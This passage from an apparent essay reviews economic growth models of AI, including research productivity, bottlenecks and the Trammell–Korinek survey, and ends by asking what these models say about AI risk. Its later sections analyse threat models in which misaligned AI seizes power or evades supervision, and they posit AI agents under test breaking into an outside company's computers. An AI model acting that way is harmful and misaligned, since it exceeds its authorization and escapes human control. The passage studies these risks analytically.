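
These numbers imply very different values of φ. If doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of discovery, research productivity falls at 1 − φ times the growth rate of technology. Bloom and colleagues report that chip density grew by 35% a year while research productivity fell by about 7% a year, so 1 − φ is 0.2 and φ is 0.8. For the whole economy, research productivity halves every 13 years, which means it falls by about 5.3% a year. If technology grew by 1.8% a year, 1 − φ is about 3 and φ is about −2. Slower technology growth would imply a lower φ.

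Ideas were therefore getting harder to find in both cases, but fully automated research would lead to a singularity only with the value of φ for chips, not with the value for the whole economy. Bloom and colleagues' finding requires only that φ be below one, while a singularity in the second example requires φ to be above zero. The economy-wide estimate is a strong argument against an explosion from automated research alone, but not against one in Trammell's case, where machines also make the goods.

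Other writers have questioned the measure itself. A comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asked why anyone should expect a given research effort to produce constant percentage growth. If each researcher adds the same absolute amount to technology every year (φ = 0), measured research productivity falls even though the next discovery takes no more work than the last. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, an online essay, cites a 2025 paper that Aghion co-wrote, in which entrepreneurs may replace a product that has become too hard to improve with a new one that has more room to improve. Declining returns within each product line therefore need not mean declining returns overall. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren’t Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell instead. If so, automating research would not remove the obstacle to getting inventions to market.

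All of this evidence is also about human researchers. To the extent that the burden of knowledge explains their falling productivity, φ could be higher for AI. Nobody has separated the effect of that burden from fishing out well enough to estimate how much higher.

### Physical limits

Some tasks may be impossible to improve much even after machines take them over. Aghion and colleagues compared computing with power generation. The Colossus, a British code-breaking machine of 1943, performed about 500,000 operations a second, and the fastest supercomputer of 2016 was more than 100 billion times as fast. Power plants have improved only modestly, and Carnot's theorem limits how much of their heat they can turn into work. For a plant operating between 600°C and 27°C, the limit is 66%. If electricity is essential, faster computing cannot make up for the slow improvement in power plants. Aghion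 and colleagues saw a warning in the fact that economic growth had not accelerated despite Moore's Law.

Output can keep growing even if efficiency reaches a limit, because people can build more power plants. Suppose machines do every task and become infinitely productive at half of them, while the other half never improve. With σ at 0.5, moving all the capital to the unimproved tasks raises output per machine fourfold. In the AK economy with a saving rate of 25%, A rises from 0.4 to 1.6, and growth rises from 5% to 35% a year. Growth then stays constant, so there is no mathematical singularity, but the rate is far above the 20% that Nordhaus used to date an economic singularity. An economy growing at that rate would eventually run out of land, energy or materials, though the chapter does not estimate when.

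### Incentives to innovate and to save

The last objection in the chapter is that AI could destroy the profits that pay for innovation. In an appendix, Aghion and colleagues modeled innovation in two stages. A new general technology arrives, and human researchers then invent a product that uses it. The inventor earns monopoly profits until a better product appears. They concluded that if AI sped up the first stage without limit, human research would become worthless and growth would fall to zero.

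Their equations do not support this conclusion. In the model, a new technology harms the firm selling the current product only once human researchers have turned it into a rival product. Even when new technologies arrive instantly, a monopoly lasts as long as this human research takes. The model then reduces to the standard one at the start of the appendix, in which research and growth are both positive. Faster technology lowers the reward for human research, but not to zero.

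Aghion, Jones and Jones also qualified the result. If machines can do the second stage too, growth can explode again. And if speeding up the first stage costs money, nobody would pay for it once the profits had disappeared. Trammell added that AI might face bottlenecks in copying ideas as well as in producing them. Inventors could also protect themselves by keeping their methods secret instead of patenting them, which Aghion and colleagues expected to become common if AI made imitation easy.

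Benzell raised a different problem with incentives. All of these models assume that people save a constant fraction of income. In models he built with co-authors, young workers save out of their wages and retired people spend their savings. Automation shifts income from the young to the old, so saving falls, sometimes by enough to leave later generations poorer. In the AK economy, if A doubles from 0.4 to 0.8 while the saving rate halves from 25% to 12.5%, growth stays at 5% a year. This would prevent an explosion only if the saving rate kept falling as fast as technology improved. That is plausible if the owners of machines spend most of their income, but much less so if they are companies and wealthy families that reinvest it.

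## Trammell and Korinek's survey of the models, 2020, and its later revisions

Benzell's objection about saving was one of many results that economists had reached in separate models, each with its own notation. In *Economic growth under transformative AI* (2020), Trammell and Korinek rewrote about a dozen of these models in a common form so that readers could see which assumption produced which outcome. Philip Trammell worked at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research center where economists and philosophers studied how to do the most good. The institute issued the survey as a working paper. Anton Korinek, of the University of Virginia, had developed some of the models himself.

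Trammell and Korinek wrote the survey to show economists which possibilities concerned "singularitarians", and singularitarians what economics could contribute. It therefore starts with a primer on production functions and the elasticity of substitution (σ).

Trammell and Korinek sorted the models by what happens to growth and wages in the long run. Growth could fall, possibly below zero. It could rise once to a higher steady rate, as it did in the Industrial Revolution. It could accelerate without limit (a Type I explosion), or output could become infinite at a finite date (a Type II explosion). With a constant workforce, wages could fall or rise more slowly than output, which lowers labor's share of income. They could also keep pace with output, which keeps that share constant, or outpace it, which raises the share.

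Trammell and Korinek gave no probabilities for these outcomes. They thought an economy might follow one of the explosive paths for some time, until land, energy or something else became scarce.

### Machines in a standard production function

In the first family of models, the economy combines capital and labor directly. Better machines alone have little lasting effect if σ is below one, so each model also changes how machines relate to workers. Nordhaus raised σ above one. Others made machines perfect substitutes for people, which is much worse for wages.

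The survey includes a simplified version of Hanson's model. Production uses equipment, labor and land, each with a constant share of income. People can turn capital into equipment or into robots, and a robot does exactly what a worker does. Suppose that equipment receives 30% of income, labor 60% and land 10%, that the human population is constant, and that technology makes capital 2% more productive each year:

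| What technology improves | Growth before robots | Growth with robots | Wages with robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment and robots | 0.9% | 18% | Fall 2% a year |
| Equipment only | 0.9% | 6% | Constant |

A worker can earn only what it costs to hire a robot for the same job. In the long run, a dollar of capital earns a constant return. If that dollar buys 2% more robot labor each year, wages must fall by 2% a year. If equipment improves but robots don't, a dollar always buys the same amount of robot labor, and wages stay constant.

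Land keeps a constant share of income in both rows. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz considered what happens if other inputs cannot easily replace land. In that case, wages stagnate while land is plentiful. Eventually the scarcity of land stops output from growing, landowners receive nearly all income, and wages fall toward zero. So full automation does not guarantee rapid growth if something other than labor is essential and in fixed supply.

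Dilip Mookherjee and Debraj Ray asked who makes the robots. In the survey's version of their model, a robot can do all of a worker's job in making ordinary goods but only part of it in making robots. Suppose robots last one period, and a worker in a robot factory, given all the capital he can use, makes three per period. If a robot can do only a quarter of his job, it makes 0.75 robots before it wears out, so it cannot replace itself. Robot production therefore still depends on people, and 100 workers can provide at most the labor of 300. Output has a higher ceiling, but growth still stops there, and people still receive most of the income.

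If a robot can do half of the factory worker's job, it makes 1.5 robots. The robot population can then grow without people, and saving alone sustains growth, even though technology never improves. Labor's share falls to zero and wages stagnate. Mookherjee and Ray called this threshold the "von Neumann singularity condition", after John von Neumann's work on self-reproducing machines. Robots that can do every other job in the economy are therefore not enough to sustain growth if they are poor at making robots.

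### How better robots could make an economy poorer

Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff published a model in 2012 in which automation reduces output through the same fall in saving that Benzell described. People live for two periods. The young work and save half their wages. The old own all the capital and consume both it and its income. Capital can again serve as equipment or as robots, and equipment and labor each receive half of income.

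Suppose that output starts at 100 and that robots are just productive enough to be worth building. They then become four times as productive:

| | Output | Total wages | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| First period | 125 | 25 | 25 |
| Every later period | 75 | 25 | 12.5 |

Output rises at first because the old already own the capital and can now make better use of it. But cheap robot labor halves wages, so the young save half as much. From the next period on, output is 25% lower than before robots improved. If robots keep improving, output continues to fall, though never below 50.

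The result requires saving to come mainly from workers, but Trammell and Korinek cite work by Andrew Berg and co-authors showing that people who live mostly on wages save a smaller fraction of their income than people who live mostly on capital. Automation that shifts income toward the owners of capital should then raise saving and growth. A government could also prevent the decline by taxing the old and giving the money to the young.

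Saving can also speed up growth. In another model by Korinek and Stiglitz, nobody saves as long as machines return less than they cost. Once robots become productive enough to make saving worthwhile, people begin to save and the stagnant economy starts to grow.

### Machines in a list of tasks

The second family divides production into tasks. Trammell and Korinek started from the model by Aghion and colleagues, in which tasks are complements and steady automation can leave income shares constant. They then allowed new tasks to be added. As in Nakamura and Zeira's model, new tasks are worth adopting only if σ is above one, and they give machines more to take over later. If people keep the same number of tasks while machines take over more and more, growth explodes (Type I), much as in Nordhaus's model, and wages accelerate even as labor's share falls to zero.

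In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, wages grow as fast as output while automation and the creation of new tasks keep pace. What happens when automation pulls ahead depends on how much people save. Suppose that new tasks make workers 2% more productive each year, that σ is 0.5, and that the fraction of tasks reserved for people shrinks by 3% a year. Automation could then add six percentage points to growth, but only if people build machines fast enough:

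| Growth that machines alone could sustain | Output growth | Wage growth | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% | 50% |
| 5% | 5% | 2% | Falls to zero |
| 20% | 8% | 8% | Constant |

In the first two rows, there are too few machines to do every task they could do. People still do some of these tasks in direct competition with machines, so their pay rises only as fast as their own productivity. In the last row, there are enough machines to do all of these tasks, and people work only where machines cannot replace them. Workers are therefore better off when the owners of capital invest more. Trammell and Korinek considered the last row the closest to present conditions, unless automation speeds up dramatically.

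### Machines that improve technology

In the third family, AI changes how fast technology improves. Trammell and Korinek based one of these models on the learning by doing in Hanson's paper. Technology improves as people and machines produce more, without separate research. Suppose technology's improvement each year is proportional to output, the population grows by 1% a year, and σ between tasks is one. The economy then grows by 2% a year when machines do a third of tasks, 5.5% when they do 45%, and 25.5% when they do 49%. When they do more than half, growth explodes (Type II).

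The sharp threshold comes from setting σ to one, as in Aghion and colleagues' example of partial automation. It also depends on the research feedback (φ), which is zero here. If φ is −2, as estimated for the whole American economy, machines have to do three-quarters of tasks before growth explodes.

Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alex Oettl modeled research as a search through combinations of existing ideas. A researcher who knows 10 ideas can form 1,024 combinations, and one who knows 100 can form about 10³⁰. If useful discoveries are proportional to the logarithm of this number, the second researcher makes ten times as many as the first. The model then reduces to Jones's idea production function, and growth does not explode. But if discoveries are proportional to a small power of the number, such as its tenth root, the second researcher makes about 500 times as many, and a Type II explosion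 follows.

AI might move research from the first case to the second by finding the few useful combinations. Drug companies already used it to identify promising combinations of chemicals. But the model also requires φ to be positive, and the economy-wide estimate is negative. Success in drug discovery is weak evidence that AI would change the relationship across all research, especially since testing a promising compound still takes time and money.

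The survey also generalizes the condition for an explosion from automated research. In Aghion and colleagues' example of fully automated research, any φ above zero was enough. The survey allows for duplicated work, represented by the exponent λ in Jones's equation, and the condition becomes φ > 1 − λ. If λ is 0.5, φ has to exceed 0.5.

Trammell and Korinek end with a table of 25 scenarios. The main ones are:

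| Assumption | Growth | Labor share | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better machines, σ below one | No lasting change | Rises to 100% | Rise |
| Ever better machines, σ above one but finite | Type I explosion | Falls to zero | Accelerate |
| Ever better machines, perfect substitutes for labor | Type I explosion | Falls to zero | Stagnate at a low level |
| The same, with land keeping a constant share | Rises once | Falls to zero | Fall to zero |
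| Perfect substitutes, with land hard to replace | No lasting change | Falls to zero | Fall to zero |
| Robots that can reproduce themselves | Rises once | Falls to zero | Stagnate at a low level |
| Ever better robots, with saving only from wages | Output falls | Falls to zero | Fall to zero |
| Steady automation of complementary tasks | Rises once | Constant | Rise with output |
| Automated research, φ above 1 − λ | Type II explosion | Depends on production | Rise with output if people make the goods |
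| Automated goods production and research | Type II explosion | Not given | Not given |

Several rows have almost the same growth outcome but opposite wage outcomes. Wages soar in Nordhaus's model, where machines are very good substitutes for workers, but stagnate in the next row, where the only difference is that machines are perfect substitutes.

### Self-replicating and self-improving machines

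Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a version for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), described automated production as letting capital "self-replicate" and automated research as letting it "self-improve". Self-replicating capital is an economy in which machines can build more machines without human labor. The production function for perfect substitutes is the simplest example:

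Y = A·K + B·L

Here B is each worker's output, and A can be read as the number of machines one machine can build in a year. As machines accumulate, the economy approaches the AK model, in which saving alone sustains growth. Self-improving capital raises A by doing research.

With automated production, 1% more machines produce 1% more output, which pays for 1% more machines, so the effect does not weaken from one round to the next.

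When only research is automated, people still have to make the goods. If technology improves by 1%, output rises by 1%, which pays for 1% more research machines. But the economy-wide estimate from Bloom and colleagues implies that 1% more research effort supports technology that is only about a third of a percent better. The next round adds a ninth of a percent, and the total approaches 1.5%. Automating research therefore raises long-run growth in technology by only 50%. If the population grows by 1% a year, the rate rises from 0.33% to 0.5%, but if the population is constant, growth still falls toward zero.

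In the September 2025 revision, Trammell and Korinek gave several reasons why research might do better than this. People exchange information slowly, so a larger AI system may gain more from extra computing power than a group of researchers gains from extra members. Research has also drawn in less able people as it has expanded, whereas laboratories could run many copies of the best AI system. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu, correcting for the declining ability of researchers, estimate the effect of 1% more research at 0.6% instead of a third of a percent.

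The figures for computing are much higher, at about 5% for semiconductors and more than 1% for the efficiency of AI software. Above 1%, each round is larger than the last, so automated research could produce an explosion in computing even if it could not produce one across the economy. But chips and software also benefit from discoveries in other fields, so these figures may overstate what computing research could achieve by itself.

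It might also do worse. AI systems may need data from real economic activity, in which case many copies of an excellent researcher would run short of new information. Some experiments have to be done in sequence, so beyond some point adding researchers does not help. In other models, firms invest in an innovation only if they expect to profit from it for long enough, which limits how quickly innovations can arrive.

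Even if the long-run gain is small, automating research could produce a temporary burst. Trammell and Korinek calculated that if AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of these chips had been doubling about every ten months. The calculation relies on a rough estimate of the brain's computing power, and no software was that efficient. But growth could continue after a burst of this size ended if the burst had produced robots able to do the remaining work, because production would then be automated as well.

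### Four versions of the survey

Trammell and Korinek have changed the survey considerably since 2020. The Global Priorities Institute version has October 2020 on its cover, but the text is dated February 2023 and includes later work. In an appendix, they prove a version of the explosion condition from Aghion and colleagues' example of partial automation. The NBER version followed in October 2023, and they rewrote it in September 2025. The *Annual Review of Economics* published the survey in 2026.

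The original subtitle described the survey as a guide to "the vast range of possibilities", and the text gave roughly equal space to opposite outcomes. The 2023 version dropped the subtitle but kept nearly all the models. It opened with the Kaldor facts and defined AI as transformative if it ended the stability of growth, the labor share, or both. Its charts showed steady American growth since 1820 but accelerating world growth over five centuries. Trammell and Korinek wrote in the abstract that AI "may break one or both of these stylized facts", and that automating production "typically" speeds up growth and lowers the labor share.

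In the 2025 abstract, Trammell and Korinek wrote that, "robustly," fully automating production alone would dramatically raise growth and lower the labor share. This wording is more confident than the 2023 sentence about what AI "may" do, but it applies only if machines can do all of the work, whereas the 2023 sentence also covered AI that automates only some of it. The change from "may" to "robustly" therefore overstates how far their views had moved, because they still gave no probability that full automation will happen.

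Part of the change comes from new arguments. The 2025 version has 12 scenarios instead of 25, and output falls in none of them. Sachs and Kotlikoff's model is now only cited, with a reply that if machines keep improving, the return on capital rises without limit, and investors who wait become enormously richer than those who spend. Trammell and Korinek showed that, under a standard description of how people trade present against future consumption, saving cannot fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating. This does not quite answer the original model, where everyone spends everything before dying. But the reply would hold if only some investors had longer horizons, since they would come to own most of the capital.

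The revision also addresses the objection that natural resources would halt growth. Resources receive less than 5% of income, and people use energy at less than 1/5,000 of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface. Trammell and Korinek therefore assume that land receives a constant 5% of income. If technology improves by 1.2% a year, output per person grows by 1.8% a year when capital receives a third of income, and by 24% a year when labor is automated and capital receives 95%.

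That is a long-run rate, and the economy could take a very long time to reach it. Suppose that people save 25% of output, 5% of capital wears out each year, and capital's share jumps to 95% overnight. Growth is then only about 3% a year at first. It takes about 80 years to reach 10% and about 200 years to reach 20%, because people have to build the machines and technology is still improving slowly. The result is robust for the long-run growth rate, but it doesn't establish how soon growth would rise "dramatically". A rapid change would require machines that improve much faster than 1.2% a year, and automated research would matter most for speeding up that improvement.

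The small share of income that resources receive today may also be misleading. Other inputs are poor substitutes for energy over short periods, and Trammell and Korinek acknowledged that resource-saving inventions may have kept the share low. If such inventions did not keep up with an automated economy, resources could become a bottleneck. Trammell and Korinek expected a substantial period of accelerating growth before any such bottleneck.

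Another new argument is that rising wages could eventually lead to full automation even if robots never get cheaper. Suppose a robot able to do any job always costs $1 million a year, while a worker earns $50,000. If wages rise by 2% a year, the robot becomes cheaper after about 150 years. Trammell and Korinek concluded that rapid growth and a collapsing labor share will probably arrive at some point even if AI progress is slow. The argument assumes that such a robot is possible at some price and that wages keep rising until then, and it gives little indication of what will happen in the next few decades.

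The models of new tasks have also largely disappeared. In their place, Trammell and Korinek argue that people have a limited set of physical and mental abilities, and that machines with all of these abilities could do any new task a person could do. This is convincing for tasks defined by what gets done, but less so for services in which customers want a human being, such as childcare, sport or religious ceremonies. The revision cites Korinek's suggestion that people may remain in demand for such services.

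The revision's conclusions about wages are no firmer than the original's, and it adds a way for wages to fall. This can happen in an economy where robots run one sector entirely and people work with equipment in the other. If robots become more productive, owners move capital out of the second sector, leaving workers with less equipment. When a third of that sector's income goes to the owners of equipment, doubling the productivity of robots cuts wages by 29%. Wages rise only if workers' productivity grows more than half as fast as that of robots.

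Land also affects wages. If land's share is 5% and all technical progress goes into machines, wages rise if σ between machines and workers is below 20 and fall if it is higher. Existing estimates of σ cannot establish whether it will be above or below 20 for future machines.

The economic data did not prompt the stronger language. In the revision, Trammell and Korinek reported that growth was not accelerating, that capital and labor were still complements, and that language models had so far brought only modest productivity gains. They also wrote that updating Nordhaus's tests to 2025 did not change his conclusions. They did not find this very reassuring, because an explosion that began in automated research might not show up in economic statistics until it was already under way.

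The tone changes most clearly in the conclusions. In the earlier version, Trammell and Korinek argued that economists had neglected explosive growth out of habit, since they usually studied only models with constant growth, and suggested that economists and futurists work together. By 2025, Trammell and Korinek were urging governments and economists to prepare for changes that might come within decades or even years. That timeframe comes from two sources outside the models: the pace of progress in AI systems, which they described separately, and forecasts that they acknowledged were partly speculative.

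## What the models implied for arguments about AI risk

Some people who worried that advanced AI might escape human control or even cause human extinction read the growth models. A participant in the forum discussion *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* recalled discussing Nordhaus's paper in 2018 with other longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future. These readers wanted to know whether AI could transform the world quickly and what people would notice beforehand. The economists had written mainly about output, wages and income shares, so their readers drew most of the conclusions about danger.

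### What the economists wrote about danger

Nordhaus briefly discussed hostile machines late in his 2015 paper. He considered autonomous weapons, people who might use powerful AI maliciously, and superintelligent machines that could become adversaries. A commenter on the forum LessWrong had not seen any other top economist acknowledge existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.

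Nordhaus thought his economic tests could give early warning of a singularity, but they could not warn of hostile machines. His equations include only capital that people own and use, so they cannot show whether machines would transform the economy before becoming able to do serious harm.

Aghion and colleagues wrote about "loss of control" only in a section on how companies are organized, and did not discuss AI as a threat. A manager who delegates more decisions gets more initiative from her subordinates, but they will sometimes make choices she would have rejected. How much she should delegate depends on how closely their preferences match hers and on whether she can reverse bad decisions. Aghion and colleagues expected managers to delegate more because AI would make subordinates easier to monitor and their mistakes easier to correct.

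AI safety researchers face the same problem with the AI system as the subordinate. Its preferences may not match its users', and its decisions may become harder for them to check or reverse as it becomes more capable. Aghion and colleagues had the right framework for this question but applied it only to human employees.

Aghion, Jones and Jones drew the idea of a singularity from futurist writing, citing Good, Vinge, Kurzweil, Yudkowsky's 2013 paper and a 1985 paper by Ray Solomonoff on how quickly AI might advance. They did not cite *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on how a superintelligent AI could escape control. One of their two opening definitions of AI, from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, describes "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", but goals play no part in their models.

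Trammell and Korinek cited Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Hanson and Anders Sandberg's survey of singularity models. In the February 2023 version of their own survey, they called existential catastrophe the subject most conspicuously absent from the economics they had reviewed. They thought economists had neglected explosive growth by choice, but had left out catastrophe because existing growth models had "no particularly obvious mechanism" by which more automation or more productive capital could endanger anyone. An economist can add a probability of disaster that rises with technology, as Charles Jones and Leopold Aschenbrenner had done. But that leaves out the scenario that worries most people concerned about AI risk, in which superintelligent systems with the wrong goals take control of the world.

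Trammell and Korinek suggested treating AI safety as a global public good that also benefits future generations. A country with 5% of the world's population would pay the full cost of its safety research but receive only about 5% of the benefit to people alive today, and an even smaller share once future generations are counted. Each country therefore has reason to spend too little and rely on the others. Environmental economists have studied the same problem with climate change, and Trammell and Korinek thought those economists' methods for pricing and funding protection could apply to AI.

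Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, later analyzed the missing scenario, a takeover by misaligned AI, among other outcomes. They thanked Benjamin Jones, Charles Jones, Trammell and Korinek for comments.

### Explosive growth as a serious possibility

The models made it harder to dismiss explosive growth as fantasy. In Nordhaus's model, growth explodes if the elasticity of substitution (σ) in production is above one, and in the model by Aghion and colleagues, it explodes if machines can do all the work in both research and production. These results come from the equations economists use to explain ordinary growth, so anyone who calls an explosion impossible has to say which condition will fail.

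Trammell and Korinek also argued from history. Steady growth of 2% to 3% a year has been normal only since the Industrial Revolution. Growth was far slower before then, and slower still before farming. In 1993, Michael Kremer modeled this acceleration as a feedback loop in which a larger population has more ideas, and better technology supports a larger population. The loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. Machines that can do research would restore it, because higher output could again produce more researchers. Trammell and Korinek concluded that economists would need a compelling theoretical reason to rule out further acceleration.

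Tom Davidson (2021) used the models to make a similar case in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk. He defined explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30% a year. After comparing long-run history with growth models in which AI replaces human labor, he concluded that economics gave no good reason to rule out explosive growth before 2100, and that sufficiently advanced AI could plausibly cause it. This answered an objection to forecasts of transformative AI, but Davidson's conclusion depended on AI being able to replace people in nearly all work.

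The reply is that coherent models are easy to find, since Sachs and Kotlikoff's model, in which better robots make an economy poorer, is coherent too. Whether growth explodes depends on what machines will be able to do, which growth theory cannot settle. The historical trend is also weaker evidence than it looks. One participant in *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* argued that periods of acceleration tend to cluster, so about forty years of relative stagnation should delay any projection from the long-run trend by at least 20 to 40 years. The participant still thought that even a singularity a century away would be one of the most important facts about the future. The models provide enough reason to study the possibility, but they don't show when it would happen.

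An argument that AI is dangerous needs more than these growth models, because the same production function describes both an economy whose machines do what people want and one whose machines do not. Explosive growth would leave people less time to correct mistakes, but the models contain no information about how likely those mistakes are.

### Bottlenecks and dangerous capabilities

Aghion and colleagues presented bottlenecks as an objection to explosive growth, and the objection extends naturally to arguments about AI risk. An AI system trying to seize power would need electricity, chips and factories, and people to run them. If physical work improves slowly, even a highly intelligent system would depend on human cooperation for years. People would have time to notice what it was doing, and they could refuse to help.

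The difficulty is that output and harm depend on different capabilities. When tasks are complements, output is limited by the tasks that machines do worst, whereas an attacker can concentrate on what they do best. Take the task model with σ at 0.5, and suppose that people do all the work until machines become free and unlimited at 1% of tasks. Output can then rise to at most

1/(1 − 0.01)² = 1.02

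times its old level. Even if machines took over 5% of tasks, output could rise by only 11%. Suppose the 1% includes finding security flaws in software or designing viruses. The danger might then increase enormously while output grew by no more than it does in an ordinary year.

Trammell and Korinek criticized forecasts that judge the importance of AI by how much companies spend on it. They noted that the cost of the Manhattan Project is a poor guide to the importance of the atomic bomb. The project cost about $2 billion, less than 1% of American output in 1944 alone.

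In Aghion and colleagues' fourth example, an AI improves itself without limit while physical tasks remain essential. Even if a fixed maximum on physical productivity prevents output from exploding, superintelligence arrives on the same date.

Attacks can have bottlenecks too. After an AI designs a virus, someone still has to produce and release it. Suppose an attack has five essential steps and the attacker has a 10% chance of completing each, so one attempt in 100,000 succeeds. If AI makes three of the steps certain, one attempt in 100 succeeds. Each attempt is then a thousand times more likely to succeed, but the two remaining steps still stop 99% of attempts. Defenders can also use AI, for example to find and fix security flaws before anyone exploits them.

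Bottlenecks can limit danger only if they affect the steps an attacker needs to take. A shortage of nurses or construction workers could hold back economic growth for decades without making a cyberattack any harder. Since 2021, economists have tried to estimate how strongly bottlenecks limit output, but these estimates do not measure how strongly bottlenecks limit harm.

### Output as a warning sign

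Many people hoped that faster economic growth would provide warning before extremely capable AI arrived. Paul Christiano (2018), an AI safety researcher, set out the best-known version of this view in *Takeoff speeds*. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He expected a slow takeoff because developers would build slightly less capable AI before extremely capable AI. The earlier systems would be very valuable, so businesses would use them and growth would accelerate.

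Even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be by far the fastest growth the world economy has ever had. Output that doubles in four years grows by 19% a year, almost exactly the rate Nordhaus uses to date the start of a singularity.

It also includes most of the explosions in the growth models. In the single-equation version of automated research, technology is proportional to

1/τ^(1/φ)

where τ is the number of years left before it becomes infinite. Because a constant number of people make the goods, output rises in the same proportion. With the research feedback (φ) at 0.5, a four-year doubling begins 13.7 years before the end and finishes 9.7 years before it. The first one-year doubling begins only 3.4 years before the end. Even a Type II explosion is thus a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition, and this is true for any positive φ below two.

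A higher φ leaves less time to respond to a warning. In this model, growth passes Nordhaus's threshold of 20% a year ten years before the singularity if φ is 0.5, five years before if φ is one, and two and a half years before if φ is two. A government that waited for that threshold before acting might have time to pass a law if φ were 0.5, but would have to act much faster if φ were two.

All of these calculations assume that AI improves smoothly. A commenter on LessWrong objected to Nordhaus that if AI became dangerous only after crossing some threshold, the economy might show no sign beforehand. Christiano replied to such arguments that AI that is bad at improving itself should come before AI that is good at it. This makes a jump without any warning less likely, but the early systems would affect output only if people used them widely.

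In *Against GDP as a Metric for Timelines and Takeoff Speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argued that someone who wants to prevent a catastrophe should care about the point of no return, after which people trying to reduce the risk have lost most of their ability to do so. AI systems might bring the world to that point through persuasion, hacking or military strategy before they had much effect on output, in which case GDP would give no warning. Growth could also accelerate well before AI became dangerous, for instance because of less general forms of automation, and so give a false warning.

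Kokotajlo's argument is a strong objection to relying on output alone, but the point of no return is very hard to measure. People might not recognize it until years later, if at all, whereas statisticians publish output figures every quarter. The argument therefore supports testing AI systems directly for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to break into computers or evade supervision. Output remains useful as evidence of how widely businesses have adopted AI.

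Labor displacement has a similar weakness as a warning sign. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, labor's share of national income levels off at about two-thirds even as machines eventually take over nearly every task. Job losses in particular occupations could be more informative, but only if developers sold their most capable systems to employers before those systems became dangerous. Most of Nordhaus's indicators of an approaching singularity are still negative.

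If AI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into an outside company's computers while the economy was growing normally, it would show that serious unauthorized action can happen without an explosion in economic output.

A single break-in could not show how often such break-ins would happen or whether AI agents could cause a catastrophe, and growth might still accelerate before a larger danger appeared. But the break-in would be a warning, and it might become public within days, whereas the first official estimate of American output for July to September normally appears in late October.

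### Bargaining power without labor

People could also lose influence even if every machine obeys its owner, as Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments and companies serve people partly because voters and customers demand it, but also because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill these roles, institutions lose a reason to take human interests into account. Companies and governments that rely on people might lose out to competitors that don't, and those with the most economic power could use it to shape laws and culture in their favor.

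The growth models support one step in this argument. Trammell and Korinek found that full automation of production drives down labor's share of income. In the earlier version of their survey, they also explained why a significant labor share should be reassuring. If an economy run by AI still needed human work, "humanity can in principle impoverish any robot overlords by going on strike".

How much damage a strike would do depends on σ as well as on labor's share. With a CES production function and σ above one, the fraction of output that remains if everyone stops working is

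(capital share)^(σ/(σ − 1))

If σ is one or below, nothing remains. The table gives the fraction of output lost:

| σ between capital and labor | Labor share 50% | Labor share 20% | Labor share 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or below | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 97% | 67% | 23% |
| 2 | 75% | 36% | 10% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 50% | 20% | 5% |

Labor's share of income understates the power of a general strike unless machines are perfect substitutes for workers. Wages reflect what one more worker adds to output, which can be very little when workers are plentiful, even if the economy cannot run without them. A falling labor share is therefore more worrying if it falls because machines can easily replace workers than if it falls because workers are abundant.

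Workers could also grow rich and still lose almost all their economic leverage. In Nordhaus's simulation, where σ is 1.25, wages soar while labor's share of income falls toward zero. When the share reaches 1%, a strike by every worker would cut output by only 5%.

Workers would find even a strong bargaining position hard to use. Billions of them would have to stop work together, and they would still need food and electricity. Owners could build machines to replace the strikers, so the strike would be a threat only until those machines were ready. Trammell and Korinek were most worried by models in which capital can reproduce itself, do research and improve itself without human input, because a strike would then achieve nothing.

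Partial automation could have the opposite effect. Aghion and colleagues describe a study of British companies by Aghion and other co-authors. It found that workers in less skilled occupations earned more at companies that did more research, and that this advantage was larger for them than for highly skilled workers. The study's explanation was that less skilled workers have more bargaining power in innovative companies, where an unreliable assistant can do more damage. Good assistants are also hard to replace because much of what they know is specific to the company. Aghion and colleagues expected the same pattern in companies that use a lot of AI, unless robots could do everything these workers do. This is a conjecture, because the data measure research spending and not AI use, but it suggests that workers' bargaining power could rise for a while before it collapsed.

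The main reply to *Gradual Disempowerment* is that people have sources of power besides their labor. Retired people do little paid work, yet they own property, vote, and receive pensions that governments hesitate to cut. Nordhaus expected people to go on owning most capital, through companies or governments. Francois thought a healthy society would depend on sharing machine owners' income with people who had only their labor. These arrangements could survive full automation if citizens put them in place while governments still needed workers. Kulveit and colleagues doubt they would last, because property and voting rights are only as secure as the institutions that enforce them.

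Oil-dependent countries offer a partial precedent, because their governments can raise money without taxing many workers. Michael Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed individual countries over long periods and found that growing reliance on natural resources did not generally make them more authoritarian. Even Ross's result would apply only imperfectly to a fully automated state, which would not need the human soldiers, police and officials who can refuse orders in an oil state.

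Voting also does little for people in countries that own few machines. Aghion and colleagues speculated that poorer countries might be unable to afford superintelligent machines and would fall further behind as richer countries used them to copy and improve technology. Many poor countries now earn export income from goods that are cheap because labor is cheap. If machines made those goods for less, these countries' citizens would need a share of income earned and taxed in countries where they cannot vote.

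## Weighing faster growth against the risk of extinction

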